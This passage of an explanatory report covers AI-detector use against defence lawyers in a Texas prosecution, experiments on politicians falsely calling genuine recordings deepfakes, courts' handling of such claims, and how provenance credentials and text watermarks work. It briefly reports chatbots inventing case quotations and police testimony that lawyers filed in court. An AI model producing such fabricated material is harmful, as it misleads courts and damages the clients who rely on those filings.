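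Koebler reports that the prosecutors explained their thin replies by telling the court they had been trying to "economize the amount of effort" they spent on the motions, because the motions had no merit and the defence appeared to be generating them almost entirely with AI.

The exhibits did not show that. Koebler describes the scores as mixed and says the filings were not rated 100% AI. The prosecutors said most of the unflagged text consisted of quotations from evidence, documents in the record and earlier court decisions. They concluded that "virtually nothing of substance" seemed to come from a human on the defence team.

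Their correction for quotations is reasonable. Suppose Pangram flags 60% of a brief, and another 30% consists of quotations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The lawyers' own text then makes up 70% of the brief, and the flagged share of that text is

0.60 / (1 − 0.30) = 86%

Anyone can count the quoted words in each filing and do this calculation. In the passage Koebler quotes, the prosecutors instead rely on what the judge could see from "a cursory review" of the results.

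Even if the 86% figure is correct, it describes only the wording. Much of a motion's substance lies in choosing the argument, the supporting evidence and the decisions to quote, and a detector can't tell whether a lawyer or a chatbot made those choices. Briefs also contain a lot of templated writing, which detectors are more likely to flag falsely. Scanning the same lawyers' briefs from before ChatGPT would show how much that matters here.

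### Four days to prepare

Two of Bhengura's lawyers, Nicole Knox and Mario Herrera, gave Koebler their side, which Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) summarises. Knox had a medical emergency while the team was preparing the case. Herrera says he prepared for a federal jury trial in four days while the lead attorney was in hospital. He says AI helped with portions of the filings, but that he reviewed and edited them and the final work was his. Knox said "AI could have never come up with our argument."

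The emergency is a good explanation for motions written in the days before the trial, but a weaker one for anything filed after the verdict. A lawyer in Herrera's position can also ask the judge for more time, and the district does not require a brief with such a request. It is unclear whether the team asked, which makes his account harder to assess.

Herrera also objected that Pangram "cannot determine who wrote a document, how it was written", or whether the document states the law correctly. He is clearly right about the law and mostly right about how a document was written. His claim about who wrote it goes too far, since Pangram seldom flags ordinary human prose as AI, and he had conceded that AI helped with portions of the filings.

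Judge Mark Pittman agreed with the prosecutors about the quality of the motions. He wrote that he was disturbed by "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", and that the filings "subtly bend the law". He noted that Bhengura was represented by three lawyers with decades of practice between them. Pittman's order is two entries after the prosecutors' filing on the docket, so he had probably seen the Pangram results, though the criticism that Koebler quotes doesn't rely on them. No later ruling on the dispute appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

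Herrera told Koebler that the prosecutors "did not identify any false citations". That counts in his favour, given how many lawyers have cited cases that a chatbot invented, but it doesn't answer Pittman. A brief can cite real decisions and misstate what they decided, much as some corrected footnotes in the MAHA report cited real studies that did not support its claims. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a search will show that the decision exists.

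### What the exhibits added

Nobody disputed that AI had helped with the briefs that carried a notice. The exhibits could therefore only help estimate how much it had contributed, between the defence's "portions" and the prosecutors' "almost entirely".

A better way to find out would be for the prosecutors to ask the judge, under the district's own rule, to make the defence mark the parts that AI prepared. Herrera and Knox know which parts those are, and they would risk discipline if they lied. They could also say whether the chatbot drafted a passage or tidied one that Herrera wrote, which Pangram's percentages don't show.

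A detector would be more useful against a brief with no notice of AI use. If Pangram flagged most of the brief but not the same lawyers' older ones, the opponent would have good reason to ask the judge whether the lawyers had falsely certified that they used no AI. The complaint that Koebler quotes is about quality and effort, not concealment.

Unlike most people who post detector scores, the prosecutors had an admission. The scores became misleading only when the prosecutors used them to argue about the merits.

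### AI use and merit

A judge decides a motion by comparing it with the statutes, the precedents and the record, whoever drafted it. Pittman's legal judgement that the motions were meritless would hold even if Herrera had written every word without AI, and Pangram's results add nothing to it. If anything, the prosecutors' argument should go in the reverse order. They could show that the motions were bad by answering them, and the use of AI might then explain why there were so many.

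A year earlier, KIPP's lawyers had shown how to do this in a case in the same district, *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025). Joy Wilson's lawyer had asked ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions and put the results into her sworn statement as quotations. KIPP's lawyers looked for the quoted language and told the court that none of it existed. There were 11 invented statements in all. Wilson's lawyer then admitted that he had used ChatGPT without disclosing it. The exposure damaged his argument because the quotations were false, and KIPP's lawyers needed no AI detector to show that.

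Judges also have reason not to dismiss an argument because it looks odd or machine-made. In 2017 a voting rights lawyer, Stephen Mortellaro, noticed that the 1996 federal ban on noncitizen voting seemed to conflict with the Constitution, which lets the states decide who may vote, and he set out the argument in a law review. Shur (2026), in *Trump’s push to punish noncitizen voters could dismantle the federal law*, reports that federal judges have now dismissed some of the administration's about 200 noncitizen voting cases on that ground. If a motion for Bhengura made the same argument, the court would have to answer it even if a chatbot had written all of it.

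### The cost of answering

The prosecutors' complaint about their workload is much stronger. A reader online can ignore text that someone else generated in a minute, but a party that opposes a motion in the Northern District of Texas normally has 14 days to file a response and brief, and the brief it is answering can run to 25 pages. If Pittman is right that these motions subtly misstated the law, they also took a lot of work to answer, because somebody had to read the cited decisions to find the errors.

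But the burden comes from the number of bad motions and the work needed to rebut each one. Three lawyers without a chatbot could impose the same burden, though more slowly, and one good AI-drafted motion imposes no unfair burden. The prosecutors weakened their complaint by insisting that the local rules could not have "envisioned" such use of AI. The rules prescribe the heading for the notice, so their drafters plainly expected briefs prepared with AI. No court wants a string of frivolous motions, and the prosecutors could have complained about those without mentioning ChatGPT.

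A meritless motion often needs only a short reply that cites the decision against it, so "economizing" is proper if the reply still answers the argument. Courts can also deal with the burden directly. The district's criminal rules let a judge direct the parties to proceed in any manner the judge considers "just and expeditious", which seems to allow a limit on further motions. In *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), the judge imposed disclosure and certification requirements after a man representing himself admitted that AI had caused inaccuracies in his part of a joint report.

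The judge in the *Wilson* case, Ed Kinkeade, ordered the lawyer to pay what KIPP had spent on the reply that exposed the quotations and to take two hours of courses on AI. Kinkeade relied partly on a rule of civil procedure that does not apply to prosecutions, but the criminal rules let a judge discipline a lawyer for "inability to conduct litigation properly". That penalty falls on the lawyer, whereas a cursory reply to a motion that deserved a full one could harm the defendant.

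### Detectors between opposing lawyers

Koebler sees the Texas filings as part of a wider change in which lawyers try to catch each other using AI and cite that use in their arguments. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told him that law firms have begun using its software, though mostly to check whether their own junior lawyers and paralegals are drafting briefs with AI. A firm that does this can ask whoever drafted the brief what happened before filing it.

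The Texas rule binds the government too. When prosecutors file a brief without a notice, they certify that AI prepared no part of it, and a defence lawyer could scan their filings as prosecutors scanned Herrera's. So far, the more damaging exposures of government work have come from checking its sources, as with the health department's "body literacy" rules. In England, a High Court judgment recorded that a prosecutor had relied on a non-existent case when deciding to continue prosecuting a child. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but said it did not change the outcome, according to Bot Mutiny. Its summary does not say whether AI was involved.

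### The client

Bhengura presumably had little say in how his lawyers drafted their motions, and he has far more to lose than they do. Herrera says Bhengura has been in custody since the verdict, and Koebler reports that the authorities are set to deport him. His defence centred on what he understood when he filled in a form, and his lawyers' use of ChatGPT two years later is no evidence about that.

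In the *Wilson* case, Kinkeade found the lawyer solely responsible, declined to sanction Wilson, and let her file her response again without the AI material. A criminal defendant needs that protection even more. In September 2026, The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) reported that New Mexico's Supreme Court had held a defence lawyer in contempt. He had used ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial, and his filing contained police testimony and witnesses that did not exist. His client was relying on that filing to challenge the conviction.

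Pittman's criticism, too, is partly about harm to the client, since he wrote that AI had undermined the lawyers' "ability to properly advocate for their client". If he is right, Bhengura may have grounds to complain about his representation. Under the Supreme Court's long-standing test, he would have to show that his lawyers' work was deficient and that there is a reasonable probability that competent work would have changed the result. He could not establish either point just by proving that a chatbot drafted the motions, though proving that his lawyers overlooked a sound defence or misread the law might help with both.

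The episode may also discourage other lawyers from disclosing AI use. Bhengura's lawyers put the notice on some of their briefs, as the rule requires, and prosecutors then cited the AI use as a reason to give the motions less attention. A lawyer who doesn't disclose avoids that but risks a sanction like the one in the *Wilson* case. Schilke and Reimann found the same dilemma outside the courts. Judges could make disclosure safer by treating the notice as a reason to check a brief's citations and quotations, and then ruling on the argument as they would on any other.

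## Calling authentic evidence AI-made: the liar's dividend

Bhengura's prosecutors pointed to AI to discredit their opponents' writing. A person seeking the liar's dividend makes the same kind of claim to disown a genuine recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in a 2019 article on deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings that AI has made or altered. The liar doesn't need to make a deepfake, because the public knows convincing ones exist.

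*Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that the liar's supporters can also make the claim, to cast doubt on acts that conflict with their view of the world.

### Doubt and loyalty

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, describe two ways a false denial could help a politician. The politician can create doubt about the facts, which they call informational uncertainty. Voters who would have thought less of the politician no longer know whether the event happened, so they withhold judgment. This should work best on people without strong party loyalties. The politician can also blame the story on enemies, which they call oppositional rallying. This gives supporters who want to stay loyal a reason to do so, and they may accept it without deciding whether the recording is real.

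A politician can dismiss authentic evidence as AI-made and also accuse opponents of making it. In 2023 someone leaked a recording in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others gave damaging opinions about the 2018 revolution and prominent leaders. Ardol replied that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, and that his opponents had made the recording with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that the recording was authentic.

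### Five experiments with American voters

Schiff and colleagues tested both kinds of denial in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark, generally about race, gender or identity. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* names the four politicians as Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. None of them was in office or running for office at the time of the experiments.

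In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. The other three used only text. In four of the five, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false denial that the researchers had written. Williamson quotes both versions of the denial in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. One included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other included "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and an appeal to the politician's supporters. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

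The table shows how much the denial raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Text, doubt | Text, rallying | Video, doubt | Video, rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Not significant | Not significant |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |
| Four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 | – | – |

A politician who falsely denies a scandal reported in text gains substantial support for a single short statement. In February 2021, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a false denial. In November 2022, the share was 58% with no response and about 49% with a false denial.

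The denial worked against video in only one of four tests. People may find it hard to doubt what they have just watched. But the denials also differed, as Schiff and colleagues acknowledge. The politician responded to a transcript by calling the story false and misleading, but responded to a video by calling it a deepfake, a claim that is harder to believe because it means somebody deliberately faked the video.

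This difference limits what the study can show about AI. Its strongest results are for politicians who dismissed a written report as misinformation, something politicians did long before chatbots existed. Only the people who watched a video read a claim that the evidence was faked with AI, and for them the dividend was weak.

The two strategies also appealed to much the same people. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. Much of the change among opponents was from strong to milder opposition. In November 2022, 72% of opposing-party voters who saw no response "strongly disagreed" that they would support the politician, compared with 55% after the doubt message and 59% after the rallying one. Voters whose opposition softened may still vote against him.

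It is less clear whether the denials changed what people believed. In the fifth experiment, participants answered whether the politician "really said" the words. About 35% believed it after a denial, compared with 44% when there was no response. Three earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant effect on belief. Some participants may have become more supportive without changing their minds about what happened, perhaps because they admired a politician who fought back.

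### Lying, denying and apologising

The third experiment compared three responses to a written report: the doubt message, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and an apology. The doubt message gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. Support after the plain denial did not differ significantly from support after either of the other two responses.

That last comparison is the closest test of Chesney and Citron's idea. If the dividend comes from people's awareness of fakes, a liar who mentions fakes should do better than one who only says "I didn't say that". The measured advantage was 0.06 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may have gained as much in the past. They also suggest that public awareness of misinformation may now make plain denials more effective too, which they can't test with their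 data.

So the experiments firmly establish that denying a true written report can pay. They don't establish that it pays more because deepfakes exist.

The false denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although only a quarter to a third of participants trusted the media to begin with. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial removed the gain in support. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant.

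The study may overstate how large the dividend is in real scandals. Participants read the denial immediately after the story, before anyone could challenge it, and the researchers had removed most clues about which news organisation reported it. A voter who knows that several reporters have confirmed a remark has more reason to reject the denial.

### A later test with video

A German experiment found a much larger liar's dividend when the evidence was video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, mostly students, real footage of an American state politician slurring words and pausing during a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented response,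 either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology.

The deepfake claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership on a seven-point scale (4.39 against 2.97 for Phelan, and 4.07 against 3.01 for Comey). It also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated, though their average answer for Comey's video was still close to "undecided".

The result is compatible with the American one because the two studies made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology in which the politician accepts that the video is real. An apology for being drunk at work could easily lower a leadership rating on its own. The gap of more than a point therefore combines any gain from the lie with any loss from the apology, and the experiment can't separate the two because it had no condition in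 which the politician stayed silent.

The researchers' own analysis supports this reading. They estimated that people thinking the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point average gap, about a sixth. The admission of drunkenness is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

Grohmann and colleagues give another reason for the difference. Participants found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. The Germans were unlikely to have seen the footage or to have any loyalty to the politicians. The type of scandal may matter too, since slowing down a recording is enough to make a sober speaker sound drunk.

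The experiments haven't shown whether better synthetic video makes deepfake claims more believable. In the American study, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the only successful denial of a video came in the later experiment. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties were strong, and its participants came from a different panel. The German experiment dates from early 2024, before the video generators Veo 3, from Google, and Sora 2, from OpenAI, appeared in 2025. No published experiment appears to have compared a deepfake claim with silence since then.

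### Four denials

In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had dismissed a video of someone throwing items from a White House window as AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of AI-generated political video, cites the story. The team's account is good evidence that the video was real, because they could find out who had been at the window and had no obvious reason to invent an incident. Trump had little to gain from the denial, since the video showed nothing very damaging. But he also gave a fair description of the liar's dividend when he remarked that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

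In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written offensive comments on a pornography site's message board more than a decade earlier. It linked the account to him through a username, an email address and biographical details. Robinson denied writing the comments and said that a wealthy opponent was using AI against him. The posts were dated long before ChatGPT, so a forger would have had to add them to the site's old records as well as write them.

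Robinson lost by about 15 percentage points, but he was already well behind, so the result can't show how much the denial helped or hurt. Unlike participants in the experiments, who read a transcript with almost no information about its origin, North Carolina's voters could read how CNN had identified the account.

In Ghana's 2024 election, the vice-presidential candidate Matthew Opoku Prempeh claimed that a recording of his campaign speech was doctored. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report that none of the expert teams that examined the footage found evidence of AI manipulation. The teams noted that AI could not yet produce a full-body deepfake from several angles with the lips, sound and hands synchronised. Two teams also used detection tools, which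 found nothing suspicious. Prempeh's camp did not respond to the findings.

Ardol's denial in Sudan convinced almost nobody who commented on it. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and classified 91.4% as distrustful. Only two replies accepted his claim. The most common reason commenters gave for doubting him was that AI could not have made the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices.

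Both the experts in Ghana and the commenters in Sudan argued partly from what AI could not do at the time. That was reasonable, but the same argument would be much weaker today. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes an AI-generated video of a news anchor that the Rapid Response Force examined in 2025. The video had intricate camera movements, consistent lighting and believable gestures. Recordings of the same speech from several independent phones, or testimony from people who heard it, remain useful however good AI becomes.

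Mohamed also looked at replies to an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Most commenters rejected it too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. The most common reason was distrust of the person who had posted it. Some commenters apparently accepted the recording as real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to be saying.

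These small samples of popular comments may not match what most Sudanese people thought, but they suggest that people judged a recording largely by whom they already trusted. Several commenters cited Ardol's poor reputation. A popular politician with the same recording and excuse might have done better.

### When audiences make the claim

In wartime, the people who falsely call a photo or video AI-made often do not appear in it. After Iran named a new supreme leader, an account on X posted that a New York Times picture of huge crowds in Tehran was AI-generated, but PolitiFact reports that a photojournalist took it. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes a viral video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop that many people online wrongly dismissed as a deepfake.

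Netanyahu wanted people to believe that video, so he gained nothing from the doubt. The charge against the Tehran picture is more like a political denial, because it would help anyone who wanted the crowds to seem smaller. But whoever posted the charge may have believed it. A sincere mistake can do the photographer as much damage as a lie, and outsiders usually can't tell the two apart.

### How often suspected fakes are real

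WITNESS says that about a third of the cases submitted to its Rapid Response Force involve authentic media that someone has falsely called AI-generated. Its accounts differ on who makes these false claims. Agunwa and Cobbinah write that in a third of the 2024 cases, politicians were trying to discredit authentic material. The 2026 comment attributes the third to "political actors or confused audiences". The second description is safer because it allows that some of the false claims were honest mistakes.

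The figure covers only cases that journalists send the force, which are important and hard to settle. Obvious fakes and easily confirmed recordings are probably rare among them, so the figure does not estimate how often suspected fakes in general turn out to be real. The other two-thirds are not all fakes. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises a talk in which WITNESS's Sam Gregory gave three examples. Two disputed recordings proved to be real. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader seemed to call for bombing civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was genuine.

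Wojciak and anlen, who work for WITNESS, write that false claims that authentic content is AI-made are increasing faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures for either. They explain that these claims are hard to answer because a fake may contain an error that gives it away, but no single feature proves that a recording is authentic. Experts have to examine the file, compare it with other evidence and understand the local setting.

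*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that raised the possibility of AI involvement. In 33 the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved, and in 13 they were almost certain. In the other 66 they were less sure or did not assess the question. The summary nevertheless describes all 112 as "AI-generated or AI-altered", though the report explains the uncertainty a few pages later. The material was false or misleading in some way, so the 112 articles are not a count of authentic recordings called fake. But the summary shows how easily a possible use of AI can be reported as a definite one.

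Most misleading images and videos are authentic but have a false description, such as the wrong place or date. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 posts with images or videos that X users had marked as misleading. About 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were authentic but falsely described, while AI had generated 16% of the images and 13% of the videos. Someone who calls a misleading war video AI-made will therefore usually be wrong about why it is misleading.

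None of these counts gives the share of public denials that are false. To measure that, researchers would have to investigate every case in a given country and period in which a politician called a recording AI-made. The sample would include honest denials by victims of real deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that if viewers find video so convincing that they reject a liar's denial, they may reject an honest one too.

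### Deepfake claims in court

In court, a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander at the International Criminal Court who, faced with a recording of himself giving an unlawful order, might say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim could delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight that judges give to the recording.

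Tesla's lawyers made a weaker version of this claim in a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in 2018 with Autopilot on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks on how safely the cars could drive themselves, including some he had made on stage at a conference. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for the recordings because Musk, like many public figures, was often the subject of deepfakes. They did not show that these recordings were fake.

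The judge, Evette Pennypacker, found the argument deeply troubling because accepting it would let famous people disown anything they had said in public, on the grounds that others might want to imitate them. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath. This was sensible because Musk knew whether he had made them, and lying under oath would have been far riskier than having lawyers raise a general doubt.

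Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, on charges that included bringing a handgun there. His lawyer suggested that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. The prosecution had more than a single video to rely on, including testimony from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about that day. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022.

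Both attempts failed, but the other side still had to respond. Draft rule 901(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to make such claims harder to raise without support. Under the existing rule 901, a party that offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine, such as testimony from someone who was present. The draft would add two steps when an opponent alleges AI fabrication:

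1. The challenger must present evidence that would support a finding that AI fabricated some or all of the item.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

Tesla's argument would have failed at the first step, because the fact that people make deepfakes of Musk is not evidence that this is one of them. If a challenger did produce evidence, the other side would have to meet a higher standard at the second step than the existing rule sets. The federal rule would not have bound a California court, though a state could adopt a similar one.

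The first step could be a problem for victims of real deepfakes. A defendant with little money might know that a recording is fake but be unable to afford an expert to show it. A court could reduce the problem by accepting other evidence, such as proof that the defendant was somewhere else at the time.

Courts would also have to decide whether a detector result is enough for the first step. Wojciak and anlen describe a video from Georgia, in the Caucasus, that a party had presented as evidence against protesters. Detection software flagged it as AI, but experts found that the cause was ordinary editing, which had blurred some areas and added a red circle to mark the important part. If a flag alone were enough, anyone could challenge genuine footage by finding a tool that flagged it. Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors had become steadily worse at telling authentic images from AI-generated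 ones as image generators improved, which is another reason to ask for more than a detector score.

Software that finds no trace of AI in a recording still can't rule out a human impersonator. This limit applied in another Georgian case, in which fact-checkers wanted to know whether a priest had really retracted his support for protests in a leaked phone call.

Rule 901(c) is not in force. In 2025 the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules decided to keep it in reserve, in case courts began to see many deepfake disputes. The committee instead sought public comment on a different proposal, about machine-generated evidence. A new federal rule normally needs public comment and Supreme Court approval, which together take well over a year, so the draft could not have become law by December 2026. Until such a rule takes effect, judges have to handle unsupported deepfake claims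 with their existing powers, as Pennypacker did.

### From a false accusation to the next denial

Each false accusation that spreads could make the next false denial more believable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a way to calculate this effect by treating the liar's dividend as the probability a viewer should assign to a genuine recording being fake.

The calculation resembles the one for a flagged text, with s and f again standing for the detector's rates of correct and false flags. But b is now the share of damaging recordings that the viewer believes to be fake, whatever the true share is. If a recording has passed the detector and carries no digital proof of its origin, the probability D that it is fake is

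D = b·(1 − s) / (b·(1 − s) + (1 − b)·(1 − f))

Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings.

| Share of recordings the viewer believes are fake | Probability that this one is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 80% | 45.7% |

Only the viewer's belief about other recordings changes from row to row; the recording and the detector stay the same. That change alone makes a very implausible excuse seem almost as likely as not to be true. If the detector caught only 50% of fakes, the figure in the middle row would double to about 34%.

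A false accusation raises b, the viewer's estimate of the share of evidence that is fake. Someone who reads that the Tehran photograph is AI-generated and never sees the correction will count it as another fake. Someone who believes a politician's false denial will also count real evidence as fake, so one liar can help the next. Correctly exposing a fake raises b too, but it makes the estimate more accurate, whereas a false accusation pushes it above the true share.

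The argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured this effect directly. An experiment to measure it would have some participants read several false accusations of AI use, then show all participants a genuine recording with a false denial. If the participants who had read the accusations believed the denial more often, the accusations would have increased the liar's dividend.

Experiments provide only partial support for the idea that falsely calling authentic evidence fake lowers trust in the media. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes work by Vaccari and Chadwick and by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that seeing deepfakes can make people trust news less or change how they see real information about public figures. Those studies did not test false claims about authentic material. Schiff and colleagues found that one false denial did not lower trust in the media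 compared with silence, and they recommend testing repeated denials. Grohmann and colleagues also found no direct effect on trust. Participants who thought the genuine video was fake did trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it beforehand.

Warnings about deepfakes may also raise b. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recommend fact-checking politicians' denials as well as the original stories, labelling synthetic content and teaching people how AI works, but they admit that raising awareness can increase uncertainty and distrust. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 897 Canadians to test whether lessons about generative AI help people tell true content from false or just make them more suspicious of everything. The article's running title, "Generative AI Decreases Believability",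 suggests the second.

The best lessons would therefore teach people how to check a particular recording, for example by looking for other footage of the same event, and would include authentic recordings that people had wrongly called fake. A general warning that anything could be AI-generated is almost the same as what the lying politician said in the American experiments.

However, Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the public may eventually stop believing repeated false denials, so that a politician who blames AI loses support. Ardol's commenters had apparently already stopped believing him. If this happened more widely, liars would gain less from blaming AI, but people targeted by real deepfakes would find it harder to be believed.

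## Provenance records, watermarks and certificates of human authorship

Few people will take the word of a writer falsely accused of using AI, or of a politician targeted by a real deepfake. Camera makers, AI companies and certifiers now offer evidence that relies less on trust. Some of this evidence can show that an AI system contributed to a work. Showing that a person made the work without AI is much harder, and no available tool can do so conclusively for text.

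### Content Credentials

A provenance record, attached to a file or kept with it, shows who or what made the file and how it changed. The main industry format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI.

When a camera that supports the format takes a picture, its software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The camera uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the device and the time. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid and the file unchanged. Photoshop can add a signed entry that lists later edits and refers back to the camera's entry, and a publisher can sign the final version. Editing the picture in software that doesn't support the format breaks this chain, because the file no longer matches the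 last signed hash.

According to the Reuters Institute, recent Google Pixel phones sign every photograph without including location or personal data, and Canon, Sony and Leica also use the format. If the photographer's camera supported signing, a signed original would have been a quick answer to the X account that called the New York Times picture of crowds in Tehran AI-generated.

The signature proves only that a camera recorded something. Andy Parsons, who heads Adobe's work on content authenticity, says credentials are "not a way to detect the truth". The Reuters Institute points out that someone could photograph an AI-generated image with such a camera, and the photo would carry a valid camera credential. An investigator might still notice reflections or the pixel grid of a screen, or ask for other pictures from the same minute.

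AI companies also sign files. Claude attaches a credential to supported image files, and anyone can check for it with the public tool on Anthropic's page *Check if content is made with Claude*. A credential from an AI company is strong evidence that its system handled the file, but not that it generated the picture. A genuine photograph may gain a Claude credential when someone asks Claude to convert it to another format. An opponent could do this deliberately and circulate the marked copy as proof that the scene never happened. The photographer could respond by producing the original.

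A description of what the AI system did would make this trick harder. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages companies to record the type of change, such as removing an object, but does not require them to.

Credentials are also easy to lose. Many platforms strip them from uploads, and a screenshot does not copy them. Adobe's Content Authenticity app also hides in the pixels a watermark that can sometimes be used to find the lost record.

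Credentials are of little use for writing. Plain text has nowhere to store them, and a signed PDF can show who signed the file and when, but not who chose the words. The novelist Jerry Falade could sign every page of a manuscript without answering the charge against him.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark for text has to be in the words themselves. Google's method, SynthID-Text, hides it in the choices a language model makes between words that would serve equally well. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token (a word or piece of a word):

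1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can calculate again.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a series of 0s and 1s, one for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. The model draws the contestants using its ordinary probabilities. A three-round tournament has eight, and a likely word may appear several times.
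4. The contestants meet in pairs. The one with the higher number for that round wins, and ties are settled at random. The overall winner becomes the next token.

This watermarking method selects only from words the model might have chosen anyway, so readers can't see the mark. When Google tested it on about 20 million Gemini responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked text, which was not statistically significant.

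A checker with the key recalculates the numbers for each token in a text and takes their average. For T tokens and m rounds,

score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (m × T)

A person who doesn't know the key picks words for reasons unrelated to these numbers, so human writing should score about 0.5. Watermarked text scores higher because tokens with 1s are more likely to be chosen.

The size of the difference depends on how much choice the model had. In a single round between two different words, at least one of them has a 1 three times out of four, so the winner's number averages 0.75. If both contestants are the same word, the average is 0.5. When c is the chance that the model draws the same word twice,

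expected number = 0.75 − 0.25c

Suppose a sentence about cold weather can end only with "grey" or "overcast", and the two are equally likely. Then c is 0.5 and the expected number is 0.625. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so c is close to 1 and the word carries no mark.

### Length and false positives

Eight word choices are too few to prove that a text is watermarked. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which the model could have swapped eight words for others. Seven of the eight match the watermark key in the marked version, and four match in ordinary text. But ordinary text would produce seven or more matches by chance about 3.5% of the time.

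The table extends the example of two equally likely words, using a one-round watermark. It shows the share of watermarked texts a checker would catch at two limits on false positives.

| Free word choices in the text | Caught, if at most 1 in 100 human texts is flagged | Caught, if at most 1 in 10,000 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | 99.7% | 90% |

A real system gets more evidence from each word choice, since Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. But in real text, the model often has little choice of word, especially in factual passages and computer code.

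Whoever runs the checker chooses the score at which a text is flagged. Dathathri and colleagues reported their main results at a false positive rate of 1%, using small open models. That rate is fine for comparing methods but far too high for accusing people, since it would flag 10,000 of a million innocent texts. They also describe a checker that gives no verdict when the score is unclear, which would suit accusations better than one that always returns yes or no.

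Watermark checks have a big advantage over detectors such as Pangram because their false positives come from chance matches with a secret key, not from a style that resembles a chatbot's. Second-language writers and people who write formal prose should therefore face no extra risk of being falsely flagged. Repeated watermark matches are also stronger evidence than repeated Pangram flags, since ten matches in separate texts are very unlikely to all be due to chance unless the texts reuse the same passages.

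### Claude's watermark and who can check it

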